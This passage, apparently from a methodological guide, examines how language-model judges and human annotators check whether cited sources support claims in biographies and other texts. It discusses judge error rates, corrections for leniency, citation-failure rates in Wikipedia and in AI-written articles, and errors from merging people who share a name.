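On a test of about 13,000 claims from ten data sets, the small model from *MiniCheck* had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking all the claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4, at 2024 prices. Cost matters for biographies because FActScore compares each claim with five passages, so even a biography of 110 to 150 words needs 130 to 205 checks.

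MiniCheck splits a long page into chunks of about 500 words and passes the claim if any one chunk supports it. If one chunk contains "he took up the post in 1987" but the name of Tomas Wrede, the invented engineer, appears only in another, the checker may reject a supported claim. Long pages also give it more chances to accept an unsupported claim. A checker that wrongly passes 3% of chunks would pass about 17% of unsupported claims on a six-chunk page if its mistakes were independent.

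A prompted LLM judge is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ask the judge whether the specific facts, numbers and dates in a claim appear in the page, whether they match and whether anything contradicts them. The judge answers 1 or 0 and gives its reason, whereas MiniCheck gives no reasons. The stated reason may not be how the model reached its verdict, but it often helps a person find a mistake. Contradicted and missing facts both get a 0, so an evaluator who wants to separate them has to change the instructions.

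### Results from 2024

Early tests of automatic judges were discouraging. In *AttributionBench*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) combined seven data sets of human verdicts on cited answers and tested judges on about 3,300 claims, half of them supported. Even after they trained GPT-3.5 on 13,000 similar examples, its F1 averaged only about 80% across supported and unsupported claims. Among judges without this training, ALCE's entailment model did about as well as GPT-4.

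Some judges were too lenient and others too strict. On a set of questions written by experts, GPT-4, answering without reasoning first, accepted about 66% of the unsupported claims and rejected 16% of the supported ones. FLAN-T5, a small model, accepted only 3% of the unsupported claims but rejected 95% of the supported ones.

When Li, Yue and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to be stricter and check every detail, it mostly made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Showing it the user's question didn't help either, because it sometimes rejected a supported claim for not answering the question.

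They also examined 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes. In 66% of them, the model had mishandled a detail. For example, a source suggested that a party leader "fell out of favor with the regime", and the model accepted the claim that he "became a traitor". Another 27% arose because the annotators had read whole web pages but the model received only excerpts, so some of its "mistakes" were reasonable judgments of the text it had.

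### Eight judges on one difficult report

Leung and colleagues tested newer models on a long report about 25 topics, from Shakespeare's comedies to penguins. They planted errors in about 60% of its cited claims, using 19 methods such as changing a date, naming the wrong person or exaggerating a number. They then used Onweller and colleagues' pipeline to extract 624 claim-citation pairs. Six language models labelled every pair, and a human reviewed all their verdicts and settled the 115 support decisions on which the models disagreed.

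The table shows how well eight judges assessed factual support. The F1 scores come from the paper. The paper gives most of the error rates only in a chart, but they can be calculated from the published F1 scores, kappas and share of supported pairs.

| Judge | F1 | False acceptance | False rejection | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.750 | 3% | 32% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.726 | 3% | 37% | 14% |
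| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.724 | 10% | 19% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.710 | 5% | 33% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.708 | 10% | 20% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.670 | 2% | 45% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 2% | 47% | 12% |

The confidence intervals for F1 all overlap, so the test can't show which judge is best. More expensive judges didn't reliably score higher, even though the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

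The judges differed much more in leniency than in F1. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini passed more than twice as many pairs. The true share of supported pairs was 18.4%. GPT-5.4-mini's pass rate was above that and would have made the report look better than it was, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was below it and would have made the report look worse.

All eight were fairly good at catching planted errors. On average, they rejected about 86% of the subtlest ones, which included crediting the wrong person, and nearly 100% of claims changed to say the opposite. Their more common mistake was rejecting claims that the source supported.

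The rates may not hold for biographies, because all the pairs came from one report. Only 115 pairs were supported, so each false rejection rate has a margin of error of about 7 to 9 points. Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had also helped to make the labels, so their measured error rates may be too low. The human reviewer saw the six models' verdicts before deciding, and people who see a model's verdict tend to agree with it.

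The share of supported pairs is oddly low. Leung and colleagues left about 40% of the claims unedited, so more than half of those must have failed too. Ordinary citation errors or overly strict labels could explain this.

### Comparisons with human judges

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of tests run by the US standards institute NIST, has compared model and human judges on a much larger scale. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) covers answers from 45 systems on 36 topics. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o each judged whether the first passage a sentence cited supported it fully, partially or not at all.

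On 22 of the topics, the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's verdicts. Their verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 56% of 6,742 pairs, a kappa of only about 0.33. The assessors found no support in 35% of pairs, and GPT-4o found none in 18%. If only full support counts as a pass and the assessors were always right, GPT-4o had a false acceptance rate of about 27% and a false rejection rate of about 26%.

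Some of GPT-4o's apparent errors were mistakes by the assessors it was compared with. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge a sample of the disagreements from scratch. On these 22 topics, that person's verdict matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time and the original assessor's 31%. Some assessors had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One marked a sentence about Taylor Swift's relationship with Harry Styles as fully supported when the passage didn't support it, perhaps because the assessor already knew about the relationship.

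GPT-4o was more useful for ranking systems. Its ranking of the 45 submissions was close to the assessors' (Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, was above 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the following year's test, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The model's average scores for whole systems were close to the human ones, but its scores on individual topics varied more. The same model rejected 47% of supported claims in Leung and colleagues' test. Both results can be right, because TREC used short passages and gave half credit for partial support, so a judge's error rates on one task are a poor guide to its error rates on another.

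Xu and colleagues built an automatic version of CiteEval, their scheme for correcting citations and rating them from 1 to 5. In it, GPT-4o follows the same steps as the human annotators. GPT-4o gives one rating directly, and a formula with a separate penalty for each type of correction produces another. The final score combines the two.

| Automatic metric | Correlation with human ratings of sentences | Correlation with human ratings of whole answers |
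|---|---|---|
| ALCE's citation recall, with an entailment model | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| A similar recall measure, with GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CiteEval's automatic metric | 0.73 | 0.67 |

CiteEval has an advantage partly because the human ratings also covered redundant citations and poor sources, which a pure support check ignores. Correlation also can't show whether a judge is lenient, because a judge that rated every sentence one point too high would have the same correlation with the human ratings as one that rated them all correctly.

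### Why leniency matters

Suppose the cited sources support 60 of 100 claims, and two judges make the same errors in opposite proportions.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 5% | 30% |
| False rejection rate | 30% | 5% |
| Supported claims passed | 42 of 60 | 57 of 60 |
| Unsupported claims passed | 2 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Reported support | 44% | 69% |

The 25-point difference comes entirely from the judges. If one study used the strict judge and another the lenient one, readers might conclude that the second study's model was much better at citing sources.

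An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them. If *s* is the true share of supported claims, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the judge will report

observed rate = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Solving this for *s* gives

true rate = (observed rate − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a* − *r*)

For the strict judge, this gives (0.44 − 0.05) ÷ 0.65, or 60%. For the lenient one, it gives (0.69 − 0.30) ÷ 0.65, also 60%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

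A judge that overstates support in one set of texts can understate it in another. In Leung and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini put support at 26% when the true figure was 18%. With the same error rates, it would put support at about 55% for biographies in which 60% of claims are supported. As the share of supported claims rises, false acceptances become less common and false rejections more common, so subtracting a fixed number of points doesn't correct the judge's figures.

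The correction has its own problems:

- **The judge may be too inaccurate.** As the two error rates approach a total of 100%, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero. GPT-4's rates on the expert questions in AttributionBench added up to about 82%, so the correction would multiply any error in the observed rate by more than five.
- **The rates may come from different material.** A judge that catches nearly every planted negation may still miss the subtler mistakes that models make on their own. Its measured false acceptance rate will then be too low, and the corrected score too high.
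- **The rates may differ between groups.** If the judge is more lenient about celebrities than about town councillors, one correction for everyone will distort the comparison between them. The same applies to comparisons between models.
- **The estimates may be imprecise.** If the strict judge's false rejection rate were 35% instead of 30%, the corrected score would be 65% instead of 60%. An impossible result, such as a negative percentage, is a sign that the error rates are wrong for these texts.

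Even a perfect correction fixes only the total. Of the 69 claims the lenient judge passed, 12 are still unsupported, and the formula doesn't show which ones.

### Typical errors and their signs

A judge may pass a claim because it learned the fact in training, not because the page contains it. This is a particular risk with famous people, since the training data contains a lot about them. The sign is a false acceptance rate that rises with fame, mainly because the judge accepts true claims that the page doesn't support. One test is to give the judge the same claims with a page about somebody else, in which case it should reject them all. It also helps to have the judge copy out the supporting sentence, and then use an ordinary program to search for it in the saved page.

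Judges also mistake a related topic for support. In the TREC test, GPT-4o sometimes rated a sentence as partially supported only because the passage had a similar theme, and it confused police with security specialists. Vague wording in the judge's reasons can reveal this error. When GPT-3.5 accepted the claim about the traitor, its stated reason was that falling out of favour "aligns with" becoming one. "Consistent with" is another phrase to look for, since a profile that mentions Wrede's career in Finland is consistent with almost any Finnish birthplace.

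A judge tends to wrongly reject claims when the evidence is scattered across a page. If this is happening, the false rejection rate will rise with page length, especially for claims that combine a name from one paragraph with a date from another. Rerunning the rejected claims with the whole page, or with larger overlapping chunks, should correct many of these errors. If the judge can't read the whole page, adding the page's title and opening paragraph to each chunk would at least identify the person.

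Sometimes the saved text is incomplete and the judge never receives the evidence. The program that saved the page may have captured a cookie notice, missed a table or stopped halfway through the article. Leung and colleagues counted a link as accessible if the server reported success, but a server can do that while showing only a login page. Warning signs are very short files, text that ends in mid-sentence, and a page for which every claim fails. Claims that cite such pages belong with the uncheckable ones until someone has looked at the original page.

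A second model may not expose any of these errors in the first. When GPT-4o and the TREC assessors disagreed, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o much more often. In Leung and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict 94% of the time, yet both rejected nearly half of the supported claims. A judge may also favour text from its own model family. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced AttrScore, found that GPT-4 was about 85% accurate on answers from Microsoft's Bing, but warned that GPT-4 had also written those answers.

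### Validating a judge on biographies

Error rates vary so much from task to task that the evaluator has to measure them on biographies like those in the study. The following procedure should be enough for most purposes.

1. **Set some people aside.** Use one group to write and improve the judge's instructions, and a separate group to measure its errors. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) followed this rule by keeping the systems that supplied examples for its prompt out of the validation.

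2. **Draw a sample for labelling.** Include people at every level of fame and text from every model in the study. As in the main study, the number of people matters more than the number of claims. For example, five claims about each of 100 people give 500 claims. If 300 turn out to be supported and 200 unsupported, a false acceptance rate of 10% has a margin of error of at least 4 points.

3. **Label the claims without seeing the judge's verdicts.** In the TREC study, agreement with GPT-4o was 72% on the topics where the assessors could see its labels, compared with 56% where they couldn't. Two people should label each claim independently, then settle their differences using the written rulings for hard cases.

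4. **Check what the judge could see.** Annotators should first judge the saved text that the judge will receive, then look at the original page. If the evidence appears only on the original, the fault lies with the collection of the page. It should still count towards the false rejection rate if the main study uses the same method.

5. **Fix the set-up and run the judge.** Record the model version, the instructions, the method of splitting pages and the cut-off for passing a claim. If any of these change later, the old error rates no longer apply.

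6. **Calculate both error rates.** Divide the wrongly passed claims by all the unsupported ones, and the wrongly rejected claims by all the supported ones. Overall agreement is not enough. The judge in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* agreed with people 86.7% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.50. Nor is it enough to check what share of the judge's passes were correct, because that share depends on how many claims were supported in the first place. GPT-5.4-mini's false acceptance rate in Leung and colleagues' test was 14%, yet 71 of the 165 pairs it passed were unsupported.

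7. **Compare the groups.** Calculate the rates separately for famous and obscure people, and for each model that wrote biographies. If they differ clearly, correct each group with its own rates. If a group is too small for that, label more claims from it.

8. **Report the raw and corrected scores.** For the confidence interval, resample people as before, but from both the labelled sample and the main study, and recalculate the error rates and the correction each time. This includes the uncertainty about the judge, which an interval around the raw score leaves out.

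9. **Read the disagreements.** Sort them by cause and improve the instructions or the page collection where possible. Then measure the error rates again on new people, because a judge tuned on its own mistakes will look better on those claims than on others.

Whatever the judge's error rates, a person should read the source for every claim about a crime, an illness or a death, including claims the judge has passed. A judge with a false acceptance rate of 5% would still pass one in 20 unsupported claims.

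## How often cited sources fail to support the text

People also cite sources that don't support what they write, so a failure rate for language models means little without a human rate to compare it with. Wikipedia is the obvious baseline for biographies. Most of the evidence on models comes from text other than biographies, such as research reports, chatbot conversations and articles about genes.

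### Wikipedia's own biographies

Walden and colleagues built the data set PeopleProfiles from 1,485 Wikipedia articles about people, including everyone studied in FActScore. They compared nearly 100,000 claims from the bodies of the articles with the pages cited for them. Introductions often have few citations because they are supposed to summarise the rest of the article, so the researchers compared nearly 50,000 claims from introductions with the article's body instead.

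GPT-4o-mini judged almost all of the claims. Three of the researchers first judged 160 body claims about ten people, with two judging each claim. They then adjusted the model's instructions until it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a modest standard, since the alpha for their own agreement was only about 0.54. They tested the instructions on the same 160 claims they had used to improve them, none of which came from an introduction.

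In the 2025 preprint, 19.3% of claims in introductions had no support in the body, and 26.5% of body claims had no support in the accessible pages they cited. The researchers revised these figures for the version published in 2026, so they are not the study's final result. "No support" meant a score of zero or less on a scale from −1 to 1. A claim with weak partial support therefore counted as supported, although it would fail the "according to" test.

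Paywalls and printed books raise the 26.5%, because some of the claims counted as unsupported cite sources that could not be checked. Walden and colleagues checked only sentences that cited at least one page anyone can open, but those sentences can cite other sources too. Suppose Wikipedia had an article on Tomas Wrede, the invented engineer, and a sentence about his appointment cited both a city web page and a printed history of Tampere. If only the book gave the year, the claim about the year would count as unsupported. Walden and colleagues found that many articles rely heavily on copyrighted books and paywalled journalism, which are legitimate sources.

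Citation habits can make the figure too high or too low. If a writer cites a book only at the start of a paragraph, the later sentences aren't counted because they have no citation, even if the book supports every word. If one of those later sentences cites another source for a single detail, its other details can be marked unsupported because their source is cited in an earlier sentence. Walden and colleagues suspect that the share of supported sentences would be lower if every sentence that should have a citation were counted. The model may also have missed some evidence, since when a body claim needed more than one sentence to support it, those sentences were on average almost nine sentences apart.

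The figure for introductions measures whether the body of the article supports their claims, not whether a cited source does. Many of the failures were dates and places of birth or death that appeared only in the introduction, which breaks Wikipedia's guidelines but isn't a bad citation. Readers who start from the introduction will still have trouble reaching a source, because for 82% of claims in introductions, the supporting sentences in the body had no citation.

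### Research reports by current models

Onweller and colleagues had their 14 models write research reports on 130 general questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 94–100% of links worked and 81–96% of citations led to a relevant page, but only 39–77% passed the fact check. The three open models scored 24–51% on that check and produced a usable cited report for at most 40% of the questions.

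The test is strict in several ways. It scores each pairing of a sentence and a citation separately, so if a sentence about Wrede takes his birthplace from one page and his career from another, both citations fail. A citation also fails if the judge is uncertain. Backward attribution also pairs citations with sentences they may not have been meant to support.

The researchers calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but they don't report its false acceptance or false rejection rate, and correcting for its errors could change the results a lot. Leung and colleagues later measured the error rates of eight judges on text from the same pipeline. With GPT-5.4-mini's error rates, the correction formula would change GPT-5.4's 48% to 50% and Claude Opus 4.5's 77% to 92%. With Claude Opus 4.6's error rates, the 48% would become 69%, and the 77% would become an impossible 114%.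 None of these corrected figures is a real estimate, because the error rates come from a single report full of planted errors, but they show why a raw 48% shouldn't be read as "half of the citations are wrong".

Results were much better on another benchmark, the FACT framework, which also tests whether a cited page supports its claim. According to Rao and colleagues, citation accuracy on FACT was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues' test used different systems and different judging, so it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed to the gap.

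Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. They limited the number of tool calls, meaning uses of a tool such as web search, and repeated the fact check at each limit.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

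The paper reports an average drop of "approximately 42%". This figure is in percentage points and averages two very different results, a fall of 62 points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its original score and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%. Most of GPT-5.4's decline came in two steps, from 2 to 10 calls and from 100 to 150, and its score barely changed in between.

Onweller and colleagues think models mix up facts when they have to combine more pages. That is plausible, since link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout, so the models were still finding suitable pages. However, a model with 150 calls may also write a longer report with more difficult claims, and the tables don't show how many citations each percentage is based on. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% in the main test, lower than at any search limit in this one, so something besides search depth must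 affect the score. Anyone testing biographies should at least record how many searches the model made for each person, because obscure people may need more.

### The right page in the wrong place

A cited source can fail to support a claim even when the model has found another page that does. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 users. The researchers also sent 1,000 of the users' prompts to models from the same four companies under controlled conditions. Where a model had searched the web, they split its answer into claims and looked for support in three places: the citation directly after the claim, the other citations in the answer, and the search results the model had retrieved but not cited.

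The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases, depending on the system. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, search results they didn't cite supported another 14–53% of claims. At least 15–20% of claims had no support in any of the places checked. The systems invented only 1–2% of the links they cited.

The total behind the 30–46% includes claims with no citation after them, so the range is not a citation accuracy rate. Grok's answers in the donated conversations averaged fewer than one cited link each, so most of its claims could not pass. Comparing the four chatbots is also risky because a model from each chatbot's own company judged its answers, though these judges agreed with people on 93% of a sample.

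If the model retrieved a page that supports a sentence in a biography but failed to cite it there, an editor can fix the sentence by moving or adding a link. If no retrieved page supports the sentence, the editor has more reason to doubt it. A judge rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims at 3.47 out of 5 when the adjacent citation supported them and 2.84 when no retrieved page did.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations in models' answers to open medical research questions. Only 0.7% led to no paper at all. One model judge classified 15.9% of the remaining citations as leading to a paper that didn't support the claim, and a judge from another model family classified 10.6% that way. Medical experts haven't yet checked either figure. In one example, a model correctly reported that a vaccine had been about 91% effective and named the right trial, but the reference number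 it gave belonged to a study of eye disease.

### Chatbot text in encyclopedias

Wiki Education's review has an advantage over these studies because people read the sources. The organisation ran a detector, Pangram, on all the new articles written through its programmes since 2022, and about half of its staff helped check the 178 articles that Pangram flagged. More than two-thirds of those failed verification.

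Wiki Education's two-thirds is a share of articles, while Walden and colleagues' 26.5% is a share of claims. They checked an average of about 66 body claims per biography, so their failure rate means 17 or 18 unsupported claims in an average article. If one unsupported sentence were enough to fail an article, nearly every Wikipedia biography would fail, and two-thirds would be a comparatively low rate. Wiki Education doesn't say what it took for an article to fail. Its finding that nearly every cited sentence failed in most of the flagged articles is more informative. That is far worse than 26.5%, even allowing for the differences in method.

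The articles were included because Pangram flagged them as reading like chatbot output, so they are not a fair sample of writing with AI. Someone who used a chatbot for a draft, then checked each source and rewrote the text, would be more likely to escape detection. Wiki Education acknowledges it has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. Most of the writers were newcomers to Wikipedia, and Wiki Education doesn't report how many of them were writing about people.

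Wiki Education doesn't report a matching review of the roughly 2,900 articles that Pangram didn't flag, so we don't know how often new editors' articles fail verification when written without a chatbot. The staff also knew that every article they checked had been flagged, which may have made them stricter. A better design would mix flagged and unflagged articles and not tell the staff which were which. From the existing figures, we can conclude only that at least 4% of all the articles, flagged and unflagged, failed.

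Wiki Education now keeps flagged text out of live articles until the writer can quote the source paragraph behind each claim. Its guide for instructors, *How do I respond to suspected AI edits and Pangram reports?*, describes a similar check. The instructor opens the source beside the student's text, looks for the information, and asks for page numbers if it is hard to find. If any of the information fails this check, the student must rewrite the contribution without AI. The guide also warns about plausible statements that are generally consistent with a source but don't seem to have come from it.

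Asking for a quotation is a good test because it prompts the writer to open the source and gives the checker a specific passage to read. The checker still has to find the quotation on the page and decide whether it supports the claim, since a chatbot can produce quotations too. The practice also hasn't yet produced a new failure rate for citations. Wiki Education reports that the share of its student programme's content flagged as AI-generated has fallen from a peak in spring 2025 to just above 10%. This shows that students are pasting in less AI text that can be detected, but not whether their citations have improved.

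Grokipedia, the encyclopedia Elon Musk launched in October 2025, publishes text produced with Grok, his company's chatbot. *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, compared some Grokipedia articles with Wikipedia's. Many of the Grokipedia articles were copied almost entirely from Wikipedia. In the parts Grokipedia had added or changed, Tuquero found text that the citations didn't support, text with no references, and misleading or opinionated claims.

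Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist repeated Wikipedia's text but added that her father had died in May 2021, citing a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that Vice published in 2017. The page was real and on a related subject, but it couldn't support the sentence because it was published before he died. A simple program could catch errors like this by comparing the date of each event with the date of the cited page.

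PolitiFact's review doesn't report how many articles it checked or a failure rate, so it shows that such errors occur but not how often. PolitiFact also had to correct the review, which had wrongly accused Grokipedia of an error about the Nobel Prize ceremony. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a much larger comparison, found that Grokipedia had many more citations per article than Wikipedia, but left checking whether those citations support the text to future research.

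### When the machine did better

In one comparison, machine-written articles had better citations than Wikipedia articles. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, built a system called WikiCrow at the research organisation FutureHouse. They used it to write 240 articles about human genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub. Experts then graded 375 statements drawn from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles, without being told which set each came from.

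| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the final count | 171 | 169 |
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The last row represents 23 statements from WikiCrow and 42 from Wikipedia. The difference of 11 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8 points, so WikiCrow's advantage could be small or quite large. The sample averaged less than one statement per article, which avoids the problem of one mistake making many claims fail together.

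Skarlinski and colleagues then read the failures themselves. They classified 12 of WikiCrow's and 26 of Wikipedia's as reasoning errors, where the text contradicted its sources, went too far beyond them or had no support in any of them. Another 10 of WikiCrow's and 16 of Wikipedia's were attribution errors, where a different source in the article probably supported the statement or the cited source was too broad, such as the front page of a database. WikiCrow's remaining failure was a trivial statement. The clearest difference was in reasoning errors, but the researchers who classified the failures had also built WikiCrow.

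The experts' instructions were more lenient than Wikipedia's rules. In *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*, a review for Wikipedia's community newspaper, Bayer reports that the experts had to decide whether the information was "correct, as cited". They could pass a statement without direct support if it gave broad context that any undergraduate biology student would know. This rule applied to both sets, but it would have favoured whichever contained more general background. An equivalent rule for biographies would let an annotator pass a famous person's birthplace from memory, which a citation check should prevent.

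WikiCrow was also much more specialised than a chatbot asked for a biography. It searched scientific papers, had a model summarise the most promising passages and score their relevance, and passed the best summaries to the model writing the article. That model was instructed to cite only those sources and to say it couldn't answer if they were insufficient. Each article cost about $4.48. Skarlinski and colleagues warn that a model such as GPT-4 working alone would still make many errors.

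A similar system might do well on biographies, particularly of scientists or politicians with extensive records. But it would have to work from newspapers, obituaries and institutional web pages, and distinguish people with the same name. WikiCrow's result shows that machine-written articles don't have to have poor citations, but we can't infer from it how reliable citations about people are.

### Which figures can be compared

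| Study | What was checked | What the percentage counts | Who judged | Without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walden and colleagues | Wikipedia biographies | Claims in sentences citing accessible pages | GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% (preprint) |
| Onweller and colleagues | Research reports by 11 leading models | Pairs of a sentence and a citation | A language model | 23–61% |
| Jeong | Answers to medical research questions | Citations that led to a real paper | Two language models | 10.6% or 15.9% |
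| Wiki Education | New articles flagged as AI-written | Whole articles | Staff | Over two-thirds |
| Skarlinski and colleagues | WikiCrow's gene articles | All graded statements | Experts | 13.5% |
| Skarlinski and colleagues | Wikipedia's gene articles | All graded statements | Experts | 24.9% |

The safest comparison is between the last two rows, because the same experts graded both sets, with the same instructions, on the same genes. Comparing models within Onweller and colleagues' test is also reasonable if the differences are large. The judge's errors probably don't explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's 77% and GPT-5 Mini's 39%, but a gap of two or three points means little. However, the models didn't all complete the same questions. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a usable report for 90% of them, and GPT-5 Mini for all of them.

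Comparisons between studies are much weaker. The two Wikipedia figures, 26.5% for biographies and 24.9% for genes, are close partly by coincidence. Only the gene figure counts uncited statements in its total, and leaving them out raises it to 28.8%. The studies also had different judges, different standards for support and different sources that the judges could open.

Onweller and colleagues' 23–61% also isn't directly comparable with the 26.5% for Wikipedia, so the two figures don't show that models are up to twice as unreliable as Wikipedia's editors. A research report usually makes more complicated statements than a biography. Onweller and colleagues also judged whole sentences, which fail if any detail is missing, while Walden and colleagues split sentences into claims and accepted partial support. The result for the 2023 search engines, where about a quarter of citations didn't help,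 doesn't make the two figures comparable either, because that study's precision score gives credit for some partial support.

None of these studies applied the same check to both model-written and human-written biographies. PeopleProfiles would be a convenient place to start, since a model could write about the same 1,485 people and the evaluator could split and judge its text in the same way. The evaluator would also need access to the cited books and paywalled articles, because leaving them out would probably penalise Wikipedia's editors more than a chatbot that mostly cites open web pages.

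## Errors about identity, role and time

A claim-by-claim check compares one statement with one page at a time, so it can miss mistakes that show up only when someone compares the statements with each other, checks who did what to whom, or checks the dates. Such mistakes are common in writing about people, and some have led to lawsuits.

### Two people in one biography

In 2023 or early 2024, the open model Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to an American football figure. No one person fits the description, but Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so the paragraph's FActScore is 100%.

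*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) uses this example to show that true claims can add up to a false biography. FActScore checks "Dick Hanley was born in 1936" and "Dick Hanley died in 1970" separately, and each is true of a different Dick Hanley. Decontextualisation doesn't help if it only replaces "he" with the name both men share.

Their revised metric, D-FActScore, checks whether all the claims fit the same person:

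1. Split the biography into claims, as FActScore does.
2. Put two claims in the same group if a reader with no background knowledge might think they describe the same person.
3. Match each group to the real person whose Wikipedia page supports the most claims in it.
4. Check every claim in the group against that person's page and no other.

If a biography *y* contains the groups *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, and *Cᵢ* is the page matched to group *Aᵢ*, then

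D-FActScore(*y*) = Σ (number of claims in *Aᵢ* that *Cᵢ* supports) ÷ (number of claims in *y*)

Suppose Tomas Wrede, the invented engineer, shares his name with a priest. A model writes a biography of ten claims as if they all described one man, but six are true only of the engineer and four only of the priest. FActScore gives the biography 100%, and D-FActScore gives it 60%. If the model had made clear that it was describing two men, the claims would form two groups, and FActScore and D-FActScore would both be 100%.

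Chiang and Lee tested how often models merge people, using 500 names drawn at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles about people or things with the same name. Each name belonged to 4.6 Wikipedia subjects on average. For each name, a search component retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and the model had to write a cited biography using only those passages. The passages kept their page titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models often had enough information to tell people apart.

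Three freelance fact-checkers then judged 100 biographies from each of three models. Without looking anything up, they first counted how many people a reader would think each biography described. They compared the claims with the Wikipedia pages only afterward.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would identify | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
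| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The last two columns explain the scores. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made clear that there were two. Llama wrote about nearly as many people but almost always presented them as one person. Llama beat Tulu on FActScore but lost to it on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises FActScore, while Tulu copied less but was better at distinguishing between people.

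They also automated the metric, using GPT-3.5 to split and group the claims and ChatGPT to check them. The automatic version ranked the three models in the same order as the fact-checkers, but its scores were too high, with Llama getting 86.4% instead of the fact-checkers' 78.4%. On all 500 names, the automatic D-FActScores for four open models were 2 to 11 points below their FActScores. The abstract gives this gap as "over 10%", but only one of the eight automatic results for open models is that large. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored less than 3 points higher than the one with 13 billion.

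These models are far too old to represent current ones, and Wikipedia's page titles made the task easier than searching the open web. But the flaw in the metric doesn't depend on the model. Chiang and Lee point out that citation recall has the same flaw, since a sentence about the swimmer can cite the swimmer's page and the next sentence can cite the footballer's. Their experiment didn't produce a clear example because the models' citation recall was only 55–73%.

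D-FActScore doesn't check whether a biography is about the person the user meant. It matches each group to whoever fits best, so a biography entirely about the priest scores 100% even if the user wanted the engineer. This made sense for Chiang and Lee's prompts, which contained only a name. When a model wrote about only one of several possible people, it chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page only about half the time. An evaluator who already knows which person is meant should skip the matching step and check every group against that person.

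Before judging any claims, the evaluator can note whom each cited page describes, using details such as birth year, occupation and home town. If two pages describe different people, the claims citing the wrong one fail, however well that page supports them. If a page has too little detail to identify anyone, the evaluator should record the identity as unconfirmed. This check takes little time because it is done once per page rather than once per claim. It is worth doing even for unusual names, since a matching name can be enough to make a model cite a page.

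### Reversed roles

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped expose a bribery scandal. According to yam News' *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), Hood said in 2023 that ChatGPT had described him as one of the people convicted and jailed for it. The name and the scandal were right, but his role was wrong.

A source about the scandal would contain almost every word of the false sentence, so a judge that treats a related topic as support may accept it. Splitting the sentence into separate claims can also hide the error. "Hood was involved in a bribery scandal" and "the scandal led to convictions" may both pass, although neither contains the accusation. It is therefore best to keep the person, the action and whoever it affected together in one claim, and to keep a cause with its effect. Chiang and Lee warn that neither metric catches a false "because" between two true facts, as in a sentence that wrongly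 blames Wrede's retirement on a bridge collapse.

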